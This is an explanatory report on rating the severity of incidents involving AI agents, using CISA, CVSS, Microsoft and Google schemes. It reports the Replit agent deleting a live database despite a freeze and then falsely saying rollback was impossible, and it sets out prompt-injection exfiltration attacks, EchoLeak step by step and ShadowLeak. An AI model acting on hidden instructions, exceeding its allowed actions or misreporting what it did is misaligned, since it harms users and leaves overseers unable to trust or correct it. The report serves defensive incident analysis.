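CISA's National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS) has eight categories and combines a list of defined answers with a numerical score. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, in force since April 2017, a federal civilian agency must notify CISA within an hour of its security team identifying an incident. The agency sends its best estimate, which it corrects later, and CISA replies within another hour with an NCISS rating.

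| Category | What it records | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | Harm to services | Victim |
| Information impact | Type of information lost, compromised or corrupted | Victim |
| Recoverability | Time and resources needed to recover | Victim |
| Location of observed activity | Part of the network where the victim detected the activity | Victim |
| Observed activity | What the attacker has been seen doing, based on the attack vector | Optional for the victim |
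| Actor characterisation | Type of attacker | CISA |
| Cross-sector dependency | A weighting for links between sectors of the economy | CISA |
| Potential impact | National effect if the victim lost all service | CISA |

*Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region*, a report on European and North American practice, describes the calculation as a weighted average. The analyst multiplies the score for each answer by the weight of its category and adds up the results. The total, from 0 to 100, determines the priority level.

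The weights are a matter of judgement. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, an official online calculator, uses the government's method with made-up values and advises organisations to substitute their own. The security company LIFARS (2018) says the score is not absolute, because different organisations care about different categories.

An average can be low even when some categories get the highest possible score. Suppose all eight categories have equal weight and each answer scores between 0 and 100. An agent publishes a company's entire customer database without interrupting any service. If the incident scores 100 for information impact and recoverability and 0 for everything else, the total is 25. Critics of CVSS objected to doing arithmetic on ranks, and that objection also applies here.

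Missing evidence can lower the score too. The calculator counts an unanswered category as 0, and US-CERT warns that the total is inaccurate until every category has an answer. With equal weights, an incident that scores 60 in five categories and has three blanks gets 37.5. If the three missing scores were each 100, the total would be 75. A company adapting the method for its agents could report the range from 37.5 to 75 instead of a single number.

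### The national severity schema

The priority levels follow a national schema that the US government released in July 2016 along with a presidential directive on responding to cyber incidents. The schema has six levels, from 0 to 5. CISA has seven labels because it divides the lowest level in two.

| Level | CISA's label | Effect on public safety, national security, the economy and similar interests |
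|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency (black) | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure, the stability of the national government or American lives |
| 4 | Severe (red) | Significant impact likely |
| 3 | High (orange) | Demonstrable impact likely |
| 2 | Medium (yellow) | Impact possible |
| 1 | Low (green) | Impact unlikely |
| 0 | Baseline, minor (blue) | Impact highly unlikely |
| 0 | Baseline, negligible (white) | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event |

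An incident at level 3 or above counts as "significant" and triggers special coordination between agencies, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET Presidential Policy Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). Under CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, three federal cybersecurity centres jointly judge the severity of potentially significant incidents and may consult the affected industry. The plan also encourages private organisations to use the schema or the scoring system.

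The schema mixes severity with likelihood. Levels 1 to 3 differ mainly in how likely an impact is, while level 4 differs from level 3 in the size of the impact. An incident that probably won't lead to a disaster could therefore get the same level as one that probably won't lead to a minor disruption.

A company also can't use the levels as its own severity bands. The theft of a month's payments might bankrupt a small manufacturer and still be level 0 or 1 nationally. The level could be higher if criminals used the same hidden instruction against thousands of companies, because the White House's definition of a significant incident includes groups of related incidents.

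### Testing the categories on an agent

CISA wrote these categories for attacks on networks. We can test how well they fit an agent by applying them to a case in which a hidden instruction in an email attachment made the invoice agent change vendors' bank details.

Functional impact is easy to underrate because an analyst looking for an interrupted service would find none. The payment run happens on time, but the money goes to the wrong accounts. CISA's highest option has "loss of control" in its title, but its definition covers only cases where a critical system is unavailable. "Significant impact to critical services" fits better, since CISA's example of it is the compromise of a local administrator's account. The rating may rise once the company shuts down the agent, because that stops a service the attack left running.

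For information impact, the victim can choose several options, which cover stolen personal data, stolen business data, stolen credentials and destroyed systems. Another option covers a suspected loss that nobody has confirmed, which is useful early on. No option covers an altered record in a system that still works, which is what happened here. NIST's 2012 table includes one, "integrity loss", and a company whose agents can edit data should add it to CISA's list.

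Observed activity, which CISA bases on the attack vector, partly fits agent incidents. An instruction hidden in an attachment counts as "email/phishing", and one the agent found on a web page counts as "web". An agent that exceeds its task without any attacker is harder to classify. "Improper usage" means an authorised user broke the organisation's rules, and it is doubtful whether software counts as a user. "Other" is safer, and "unknown" is acceptable in a first report.

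#### Where the activity took place

CISA divides a network into seven levels, from the zone that faces the internet to safety systems such as fire suppression. An agent can act on several levels at once. The invoice agent may run on its vendor's servers, outside the company's network. It reads a mailbox on the business network, which is level 2. It also edits a payment ledger, which could be at level 4, the zone between the business network and critical systems, because CISA puts some internal financial systems there.

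CISA asks where the victim detected the activity. If staff first spot the attack in the mailbox, a literal answer would be level 2, even though the damage is in the ledger. For an agent, a more informative answer is the most critical system in which it took an unauthorised action. The team can identify that system by listing those that accept the agent's credentials and checking each one's own logs. If some of those logs are missing, the team should record the highest level it can confirm and note that the true level may be higher.

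#### Who the actor was

CISA assesses the type of attacker and doesn't expect victims to do so. The White House also acknowledged that the perpetrator may be unknown in the early stages of an incident. With agents, it may also be unclear whether there was a perpetrator. If a log entry shows that the invoice agent updated a vendor's record, the cause could be a hidden instruction, a request from a dishonest employee or a mistake by the model. To determine which, investigators need the text the agent read and the request it was working on, as well as a list of its actions.

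If that text is missing, running the agent again may not settle the question. Suppose the team finds a suspicious invoice whose hidden instruction works one time in ten. If the team gives the agent the invoice ten times, there is about a 35% chance (0.9 to the power of 10) that the instruction fails every time.

The actor category can also change the score when the damage stays the same. Suppose all eight categories have equal weight and the actor is left blank at first. If CISA later identifies a criminal group that scores 80, the total rises by 10 points. A company that wants its grade to reflect only harm should record the actor separately.

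#### Recovery with incomplete logs

CISA uses the same four recoverability ratings as NIST's 2012 guide. For an agent that edits records, the rating depends heavily on whether anyone knows which records it edited. Suppose the ledger holds 4,000 vendors and the agent changed 31 of them. With a complete log and a backup, staff could restore the 31 accounts in an afternoon, so recoverability is "regular". Without the log or a clean backup, they might have to call every vendor, which would take about 667 hours at ten minutes a call. That time is predictable, but the company would need extra staff, so the rating is "supplemented". If the agent could also write to other systems that keep no history of changes, nobody could predict how long the search would take, and the rating would be "extended".

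The attacker did the same damage in all three cases. Poor logs make recovery harder and so raise this rating, but they leave other categories blank, which lowers the total score. Disclosure is different because no log can make published data secret again, though a complete log would still show whose data it was.

#### The national categories

The last two categories provide little information about the agent. Cross-sector dependency comes from government analysis, and potential impact estimates the harm to the country if the victim lost all service. That estimate would be high for a power company whether its agent handled invoices or controlled equipment. A company grading its own incidents could replace these categories with the number of customers and other systems that depend on the agent.

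### One incident, three grades

In this invented example, the company pays its vendors every Friday. Each time it learns something important about the incident, it answers NIST's three questions and then chooses one of its own four severity bands.

| When | What the team knows | Answers | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A clerk notices a vendor's new bank account in an unexpected country. The agent's log covers seven days and shows one edited record. No money has gone to that account. | Functional impact none, integrity loss, recoverability regular | Medium |
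| Tuesday | The ledger's own log covers a year and shows 31 edited records over three weeks. Payments of $620,000 have gone to false accounts. The company suspends all vendor payments. | Functional impact high, integrity loss, recoverability extended | Critical |
| The following Monday | Banks have returned $590,000. Staff have restored all 31 records and payments have resumed. Mail logs show that the agent sent no data outside the company. | Functional impact none, integrity loss, recoverability supplemented | High |

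On Tuesday the grade rose mainly because the team discovered losses that had already occurred. It later fell because the banks returned money, which reduced the actual loss. The company still chose "high" because it lost $30,000 and an attacker could redirect payments for three weeks.

The team should keep all three grades, with the time and reason for each. If it kept only the last, a later reader might not understand why the company suspended every payment. If it kept only the highest, its annual figures would make the theft look worse than it turned out to be. Monday's grade also shows how much the grading depended on the ledger's log. If that log had also covered only seven days, the incident might have stayed at medium until unpaid vendors began to complain.

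## Privilege: what the agent was able to do

The invoice agent could send $620,000 to false accounts only because the ledger let it edit vendors' bank details. That permission is a privilege, which is anything the technology allows an account or agent to read, change, delete or authorise, regardless of its instructions. In joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK conclude that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. They warn that lapses in managing privileges can turn a faulty agent's effects from minor to catastrophic.

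### Privileges required and privileges held

In CVSS, the privileges an attacker needs lower the score, while the privileges the agent holds raise it through the impact metrics.

Suppose an attacker can hijack an agent over the internet without an account or any help from a user. If the agent can disclose only a little restricted data, the CVSS 3.1 score is 5.3 (medium). If the agent has full control of the server it runs on, the score is 9.8 (critical). Exploitability is 3.887 in both cases, so the difference comes from impact, which rises from 1.412 to 5.873. The table uses NVD's equations to show how the scores change if the attacker needs an account first, with scope unchanged.

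| What the attacker gains through the agent | No account needed | Ordinary account needed | Administrator's account needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little restricted data | 5.3 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Full control of the server | 9.8 | 8.8 | 7.2 |

Broader agent privileges add 4.5 points in every column, and requiring the attacker to have an administrator's account subtracts 2.6 points in both rows. A rater who mistakenly enters "high" for privileges required because the agent runs as an administrator would score the worst case 7.2 instead of 9.8, lowering the rating from critical to high.

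DigiCert's *Assess severity of a vulnerability* advises companies to treat a flaw that only administrators can exploit as a higher risk if many of their users have elevated privileges. The same reasoning applies to agents, because each agent with an administrator's account gives attackers another account to take over.

FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) tells analysts to score only what the attacker gains, so the same agent can get different scores depending on who attacks it. If an accountant uses an agent that can read only the contracts the accountant can already read, the accountant gains nothing by tricking it, and the score is 0. But a stranger who tricks the agent with an emailed document could gain access to all of those contracts.

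### A ladder of privilege

Suppose the invoice agent starts with access only to public information, and the company keeps adding permissions without removing any. At every step, a stranger can hijack the agent over the network without an account or a user's help. "Production" systems are the live ones a business depends on, not the copies used for development and testing.

| Step | What the agent can now do | Version 3.1 score | What changes in the rating |
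|---|---|---|---|
| Public reading | Look up vendors in a public register | 0 | The attacker learns nothing secret, though the agent's answers could still mislead staff. |
| Private reading | Read contracts and bank details | 5.3 or 7.5 | Confidentiality is now at risk. The score depends on how serious the disclosure is. |
| Limited writing | Correct vendors' phone numbers | 8.2 | There is a low integrity impact as well as a high confidentiality impact. |
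| Production writing | Edit bank details in the live ledger | 9.1 | The integrity impact becomes high, and the flaw becomes critical. |
| Administration | Change the ledger's settings or shut it down | 9.8 | Availability is now at risk too. |
| Granting access | Create accounts and give them permissions | 9.8, or 10.0 if scope changes | The score hardly moves, but the attacker may keep access after the company disables the agent. |

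The scores are least informative about the top step. An attacker who uses the agent to create three administrator accounts still has them after the company cancels the agent's credentials. The team would have to check every account and permission the agent could have created, which could make recovery much slower. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They also want any delegation of access to have approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

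A lower step can be more dangerous than a higher one. For example, an agent that can read every employee's medical file may be more dangerous than one that can edit a test calendar. Some access to private data can also lead to a higher step. An agent with access to a mailbox can read password-reset messages, which an attacker might use to take over an administrator's account.

Reading private data doesn't by itself disclose it to an outsider. The rater should check whether the agent can send email, open web addresses or reply to strangers, because any of these could carry the data out.

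Stanford University's *Know Your Risks* uses similar distinctions to classify agents before they are deployed. The low tier is for systems that can only read low-risk data and whose effects are easy to reverse. The moderate tier includes limited use of tools within defined workflows, and the high tier includes agents that work across systems of record without human oversight or take actions that are hard to undo. The tiers overlap, since an agent that updates one administrative record in a fixed workflow could fit either moderate or high. During an incident, they still give the team a starting point for estimating the possible damage.

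### Borrowed privileges and the confused deputy

An agent usually gets its privileges from the person or account it acts under. Stanford distinguishes individual agents from internal workflow agents. An individual agent, such as a writing assistant, acts under one person's credentials and inherits that person's access. An internal workflow agent, such as one that sorts IT requests, uses a departmental or service account, which often has elevated privileges. Stanford considers data leaks the main risk of individual agents and privileged actions at scale the main risk of workflow agents.

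Agents can also pass work to other agents. If one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the trusted agent can affect both. A rater who looks only at the compromised account's permissions would underestimate what the attacker could do.

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its privileges because someone with fewer privileges tricked it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. The company checks the agent's permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The audit logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent doing the work.

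The severity rating should reflect the agent's access to contracts and payments. A team that rated only the compromised tool might call the incident low severity, since the tool had little access of its own.

In another of the agencies' examples, an agent installs security patches and has broad write access to files. An insider who doesn't belong to the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. If the insider has an ordinary account and the analyst treats the deletion as a high integrity impact on a system reached over the network, the CVSS score is 6.5, or medium.

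An agent can also keep permissions after the reason for them has gone. The agencies describe a support agent that relies on stored authorisation decisions instead of checking each request. When an attacker compromises its scheduling component, the agent can still use sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to agents that handle billing and refunds. To limit such damage, the agencies recommend giving each agent only the access its task needs, issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and checking authorisation on every request. CVSS has no metric for how an agent obtained its access, whereas AIVSS has separate factors for tools and identity.

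### Approval and reversibility

If an agent can't change bank details until an accountant approves the new number, someone who hijacks the agent can only propose a change. CVSS 3.1 treats that approval as user interaction, which lowers the score of an attack that damages only integrity from 7.5 to 6.5. The impact stays the same, which makes sense because the loss is the same if the accountant approves a false number.

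The agent's software has to enforce the approval, because the agent may fail to follow a prompt that tells it to ask first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They suggest requiring it for system resets, deletion of critical records and sending data outside the network. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* recommends giving the user the final decision on irreversible actions with serious consequences.

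How well approval limits an agent also depends on what the approver sees. A person who gets 50 requests a day, each labelled "update vendor record", is unlikely to catch the one that redirects a payment. And if a company requires approval only for changes, an agent may still read private data and leak it without approval.

An agent's actions do less harm if staff can reverse them. If the ledger keeps every old account number, staff can undo a false edit quickly, although they may not recover a payment that has already gone out. The CVSS 3.1 base metrics don't account for backups, so the same edit gets the same score with or without a working one. NIST's 2012 questions cover reversibility under recoverability.

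When rating a possible attack, a team should count an approval only if software enforces it, and a backup only if someone has tested restoring it. Otherwise a control that doesn't work in practice could lower the rating.

### Microsoft's bug bars

A bug bar is a vendor's published table that assigns a severity to each type of flaw and impact. Microsoft has one for AI systems. Its levels are critical, important, moderate and low, so "important" takes the place of "high". The row for prompt injection distinguishes these cases:

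| What the attacker can do | User interaction | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | None | Critical |
| Steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Some, such as one or more clicks | Important |
| Influence the model's output | Not specified | None listed |

Microsoft, like FIRST, looks at what the attacker gains. Someone who tricks an assistant into revealing only their own files does not meet Microsoft's condition, because the data must belong to another user. Performing privileged actions on someone else's behalf is the confused deputy problem.

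The row doesn't distinguish between reading and writing. An agent that can only read a colleague's mail can still have a critical flaw if an attacker can steal the mail without anyone clicking anything. Under CVSS 3.1, the same theft scores at most 7.5, which is rated high, if scope doesn't change. The row also doesn't distinguish between the higher levels of privilege. Flaws in an agent that can send messages as another user and in one that can delete a production database could both be critical. Microsoft uses the table as a guideline and also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit. It has separate tables, based on how the data is classified, for flaws that reveal training data or other users' inputs.

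A single click affects the severity rating more in the AI table than in Microsoft's bug bar for Windows. For Windows, a flaw that lets an attacker run code when a user clicks a link in an email or opens a file without a warning can remain critical, because Microsoft doesn't count these actions as "extensive user interaction". Actions such as typing in a web address or clicking through a decision dialog do count, regardless of how clear the dialog is or how likely users are to accept it. In the AI table, one click is enough to reduce the severity from critical to important. If an employee has to click "summarise" before an agent reads a poisoned invoice, the rating falls even though the click gives the employee no warning.

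#### When a flaw combines with normal behaviour

The Windows bug bar also has a rule for flaws that attackers can combine with "by-design" behaviour, meaning things the software is supposed to do. If the combination achieves a more serious class of attack, Microsoft rates the flaw at the higher class.

The rule would suit agents well. Suppose a flaw lets an outsider add a comment to a vendor's record. On its own, this is minor tampering. But the invoice agent reads comments and pays vendors by design, so the outsider could use a comment to trigger a payment. The severity rating should then reflect the payment. Microsoft wrote the rule for Windows and doesn't repeat it in the AI bug bar, so a company that applies it to agents is extending it.

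FIRST has a related method for scoring attacks that exploit several vulnerabilities in sequence. The analyst combines the least restrictive exploitability values with the most serious impact values, and also lists each vulnerability with its own score. Suppose a flaw that scores 7.2 lets an application's administrator take over the server. If an AI support agent uses the administrator's account and follows instructions hidden in customers' emails, an attacker can exploit that flaw without an account, so the combined score is 9.8.

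FIRST's method combines vulnerabilities, so it doesn't cover the invoice agent's ability to pay vendors, which isn't a vulnerability. Microsoft's rule covers that ability directly. But if an agent has very broad permissions, a minor flaw in almost anything it reads could be rated critical under that rule. The security team would then need another way to decide which flaws to fix first.

### What Google pays for unauthorised actions

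Google's reward rules give more weight to write actions than Microsoft's table does. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a programme that pays outside researchers for reporting flaws in Google's AI products. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, the programme's most serious category covers attacks that change a victim's account or data in a way that clearly affects security.

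| Attack | Flagship products | Standard products | Other products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the victim's account or data | $20,000 | $15,000 | Not reported |
| Steals sensitive data | $15,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |

These are the maximum amounts SecurityWeek reported. Bonuses can raise the top payment to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Flagship products include Search, Gemini Apps and Google Workspace.

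The maximum reward for reporting an unauthorised change is a third higher than for data theft in a flagship product, but the same in a standard product. Rewards are only rough evidence of severity because they also depend on the product's tier and the quality of the report.

OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives an example of each type of attack. In one, a hidden prompt makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, a prompt makes an agent summarise all of someone's email and send the summary to the attacker. The owner can relock the door, but a burglar may already be inside. For the email attack, the agent needs permission to send as well as to read.

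Google had already accepted some reports of this kind. Its earlier criteria, which Dark Reading reproduced, covered prompt injections that were invisible to victims and changed their accounts or assets. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also invite reports of ways to misuse features that work as designed. Google says it often shouldn't disable such features, but should add protections against misuse at scale.

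All these rules concern attacks or deliberate misuse, but Google's own definition of a "rogue action" also includes actions an agent accidentally takes against its user's intent.

### The Replit deletion

In a well-known accident of this kind in July 2025, an agent from Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing the agent, which builds software from customers' descriptions. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to production systems. Lemkin's instructions also required the agent to show all proposed changes before making them, as SFist (2025) reported.

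Despite the freeze and the instruction, the agent could still write to the database, which is production writing on the ladder.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run unauthorised commands and had "panicked" when queries came back empty. It also rated its own action 95 out of 100 on a "data catastrophe scale", according to Tom's Hardware. A model generated these replies after the event, so they are weak evidence of the deletion's cause or severity.

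The agent made an error that mattered for the rating when it said that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin then tried a rollback and posted that "the rollback did work", as LatestLY shows. Fortune describes the recovery as manual. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

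Some accounts kept the earlier version of events. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an international incident monitor with AI-generated text, refers to "permanent data loss". A severity rating based on that entry alone would probably be too high.

Under NIST's 2012 questions, the deletion was an integrity loss from the start. While Lemkin believed that no copy survived, "not recoverable" was a reasonable answer to the recoverability question, and a business that depended on the database could have justified a critical grade. After the rollback, recoverability was probably "regular", and a high or medium grade would have been easier to defend. The functional impact is harder to judge, because Fortune describes the project as an experiment but the database as live. According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a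 rollback affects edits, database changes and the conversation with the AI, so investigators should save a copy of the conversation first.

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, so that an agent building software can't write to the production database. It also improved rollbacks to make mistakes easier to reverse, and worked on a planning mode in which users can discuss a project without risking its code.

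#### If the agent had been read-only

If the agent had had read-only access, the database would have rejected the delete command and the records would have survived, leaving Lemkin nothing to recover. The attempt would still be worth recording because the agent tried to break the freeze. It might even count as an incident under the US statutory definition if the freeze was part of a security policy, but a low rating would be enough.

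The vulnerability rating for the same agent would fall much less. Suppose a stranger could hijack the agent with a hidden instruction and had a way to get data out. If the agent could read and write the whole database, the flaw's CVSS 3.1 score would be 9.1, because FIRST counts deleted data as a loss of integrity, not availability, if the service keeps running. If losing the data also stopped the service, the score would be 9.8. If the agent had read-only access, the score would be 7.5, since the attacker could still copy every record. Under Microsoft's table, the flaw would remain critical if the records belonged to another user and the attack needed no clicks.

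## Data sensitivity: what the agent could reach or reveal

Data sensitivity is the harm that would follow if someone disclosed, altered or lost particular data. When an attacker copies a company's records, the harm depends on what the records contain, who gets them and how many people they concern.

### Access, exposure and exfiltration

Accounts of a leak often don't distinguish between four facts: what the agent could read, what it did read, what left the organisation and who received it. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the invoice agent email vendors' bank details to a stranger. The figures in this example are invented.

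| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What could the agent read? | Files on 4,000 vendors | The permissions of its account |
| What did it read? | Files on 260 vendors | The file store's access log |
| What left the organisation? | Bank details of 40 vendors | The outgoing email |
| Who received it? | An address nobody at the company recognises | The mail log |

The same incident could be reported as exposing 4,000 vendors or 40, depending on whether the report counts every vendor whose files the agent could reach or only those whose files it read. The first severity rating usually has to use the larger figure, and the team can lower the rating only as far as the logs allow. If the file store doesn't record who opens a file, the team can't rule out that the agent read the files of all 4,000.

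Who receives the data can change the rating even when the other three answers stay the same. A colleague in another department can delete the email and confirm that it's gone, but a criminal won't. If the agent posted the data on a public web page, the company may never learn who copied it.

Exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of an organisation, is harder to detect when an agent runs on its provider's servers. In the ShadowLeak attack, an email with visually hidden instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a connected Gmail inbox for sensitive data and visit a web address that carried the data to the attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the request came from the provider's side, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring might have no trace of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June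 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no evidence that anyone used it against real victims, but a team investigating a similar leak would need the provider's logs before concluding that no data had left.

### How many people, and for how long

A flaw that discloses every record in a system gets the same CVSS confidentiality value whether the system has 40 customers or 4 million. The company still needs to count the people affected, because it may have to warn them. But the count alone can mislead, because a therapist's notes on one patient could do more harm than 10,000 postcodes.

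Severity also depends on whether anyone can change the data afterwards. An administrator can replace a leaked password in minutes, and a bank can issue a new card in days. The harm from a leaked password therefore depends heavily on how long it kept working and whether anyone used it. A patient can't replace a leaked diagnosis, so the company can only try to stop it spreading further and help the patient.

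Credentials rank high even though they contain no personal information, because whoever holds one can act as the account it belongs to. An API key, which one program uses to identify itself to another, might give access to a database of a million people's records. FIRST counts the theft of an administrator's password or a web server's private encryption keys as a "high" confidentiality loss.

A credential's rating should depend on what it gives access to. A key to an empty test system can be rated low. If the company revokes a key to the payment ledger and complete logs show that nobody used it, the incident's rating can drop, though the original flaw is still as serious as before.

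### Microsoft's data classes

Microsoft sorts the data in its online services into four classes by how much exposing, altering or destroying it would harm the business or its shareholders, partners or customers.

| Class | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Highly confidential | Significant harm | Payment data, customer data, software tokens, sales plans |
| Confidential | Moderate harm | Confidential source code, business account data |
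| General | Business data not meant for the public | Postcodes not linked to a person, real-time location data |
| Public | Meant for the public | Open source code, announced financial reports |

Microsoft puts software tokens in the same class as payment data. It rates a flaw in access control as critical, important, moderate or low, depending on which of the four classes of data an attacker could access. The data an attacker could access is the first of the four facts.

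A company that borrows these classes should check the examples against its own data. Microsoft lists real-time location as only "general". That may suit delivery vans, but revealing the location of someone hiding from a violent partner could get that person killed. Microsoft allows exceptions case by case.

#### Information inferred from a model

A model can reveal data that the agent has no permission to open. Suppose a vendor trained the invoice agent's model on its customers' contracts. An attacker might recover some of the terms by questioning the model, and no log would show anyone opening a contract.

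Microsoft rates such attacks by the class of the data they reveal. For model theft, the class is that of the model itself.

| What the attacker learns | Highly confidential or confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data (membership inference) | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A property of the training data as a whole, such as the share of sensitive records (property inference) | Moderate | Low | Low |
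| An unknown detail of a partly known record (attribute inference) | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A sufficiently accurate copy of a training record (reconstruction) | Important | Moderate | Low |
| What another user typed (input extraction) | Important | Low | Low |
| How to build a working copy of the model (model theft) | Critical | Important | Low |

In attribute inference, an attacker who knows part of a record uses the model's answers to fill in the rest. The same technique can be rated low or important depending on the data. The flaw is low if the missing detail comes from an announced financial report and important if it comes from a confidential customer file. The attacker must also be able to reach sufficient confidence in the answer, so a method that is barely better than guessing doesn't qualify.

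The boundaries between techniques can be unclear. In an earlier guide for Microsoft, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) used predicting surgical procedures from age, gender and hospital as an example of membership inference. In the current table, this example looks more like attribute inference, which would raise the rating for confidential records from moderate to important.

The choice of row matters even more for agents. If a crafted question makes a model reveal another user's confidential input, the input extraction row applies and the flaw is rated important. If a prompt injection makes an agent send the same text to an attacker without the user clicking anything, the flaw is rated critical. The prompt injection row doesn't mention data classes, so taken literally, it rates a leak of trivial data the same as a leak of payroll records.

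### The confidentiality requirement in CVSS

CVSS can rate the exposure of payroll data as more severe than the exposure of a lunch order, but it does so outside the base score, through an environmental metric called the confidentiality requirement. FIRST defines this requirement as high if a loss of confidentiality would probably be catastrophic for the organisation or people associated with it, medium if the effect would probably be serious, and low if it would probably be limited. In version 3.1, the formula multiplies the confidentiality impact by 1.5 for high, 1 for medium and 0.5 for low.

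Suppose someone with an ordinary account can make an agent disclose everything it can read, over the network and without another person's help, but can't change or shut down anything. CVSS abbreviates this as AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N. The exploitability score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or 2.835. Only confidentiality is affected, so the impact score is 6.42 times the confidentiality weight.

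| Confidentiality requirement | Weighted value | Impact | Impact + exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28 | 1.798 | 4.633 | 4.7 (medium) |
| Medium | 1 × 0.56 = 0.56 | 3.595 | 6.430 | 6.5 (medium) |
| High | 1.5 × 0.56 = 0.84 | 5.393 | 8.228 | 8.3 (high) |

The same flaw scores 4.7 in an agent that answers questions about the canteen and 8.3 in one that reads merger documents. The published score would be 6.5 in both cases, because published scores usually don't adjust for how sensitive the data is. HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of flaws, is an exception. Its *CVSS 3.0* explains that its scores include an environmental score for the affected asset and can therefore differ widely from those of FIRST's calculator.

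In CVSS 3.1, leaving the confidentiality requirement blank has the same effect as setting it to medium. CVSS 4.0 treats a blank as high. A company with very sensitive data therefore has to change the default to raise its scores under 3.1, and a company with trivial data has to change it to lower its scores under 4.0.

The requirement has less effect on the scores of agents with broad permissions. If the attacker in the example could also change everything and shut the system down, the 3.1 score would be 8.8 with either a medium or a high requirement, because the formula caps the combined loss. A low requirement would reduce it only to 8.4. The score for an agent with administrator access therefore depends little on how sensitive its data is.

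### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, also known as CVE-2025-32711, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot leak data. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the attack worked:

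1. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions that seemed meant for a person. It never mentioned AI, and Microsoft's prompt injection filter let it through.
2. The email repeated the instructions under headings such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions.
3. When the employee asked Copilot a question on one of those subjects, Copilot added the email to its context, the text from which the model writes its answer. The context could also contain internal documents.
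4. The instructions made Copilot pick out the most sensitive information in the context and write it into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but it missed links written in a less common format.
5. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically. Microsoft's security policy blocked unknown sites, so the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the policy allowed. That service contacted the attacker's server and delivered the data.

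The email also told its "recipient" never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer didn't reveal where the instructions came from.

In a blog post, Willison points to three conditions behind such attacks: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a route for sending data out. Without the Teams route or a similar one, Copilot could still have read the same files, but the attacker would have received nothing.

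In this case, Copilot could reach the employee's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats, as well as internal SharePoint sites. But for any one question, it read only what it had retrieved into the context, along with the earlier conversation and details such as the user's name. The proof of concept requested only the most sensitive item in that context. Whoever controlled the server would have received it.

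Nobody is known to have obtained data through EchoLeak outside the researchers' proof-of-concept tests. The researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fully fixed it in May on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and the flaw was made public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, report no evidence of real attacks, although they call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system. EchoLeak was a severe vulnerability, but a company with no sign of exploitation has no data breach to rate.

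#### Why Microsoft and NVD disagreed

GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces two CVSS 3.1 ratings of EchoLeak. Microsoft rated it 9.3 (critical) and NVD rated it 7.5 (high). They agreed on six of the eight metrics. Microsoft rated the scope as changed and the integrity impact as low, while NVD rated the scope as unchanged and the integrity impact as none. The CVSS formula shows how much each of these choices affects the score.

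| Integrity impact | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 (NVD) | 8.6 |
| Low | 8.2 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Neither choice alone would make the flaw critical. Changed scope adds 1.1 points, low integrity adds 0.7, and together they add 1.8.

Both sets of choices are defensible. An analyst could argue that scope changed because an outsider's email reached through Copilot into mail and files under other access controls, or that it didn't because Copilot used access it already had. The integrity rating is also arguable. The attacker altered Copilot's answer by inserting an image and hiding the source, but the attack changed no stored files, and Microsoft's description of the flaw mentions only disclosure. Ravia goes further than either rater, describing a "complete compromise" of data integrity. With changed scope, a high integrity impact would give a score of 10.0, but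 none of the steps he describes alters a company's records.

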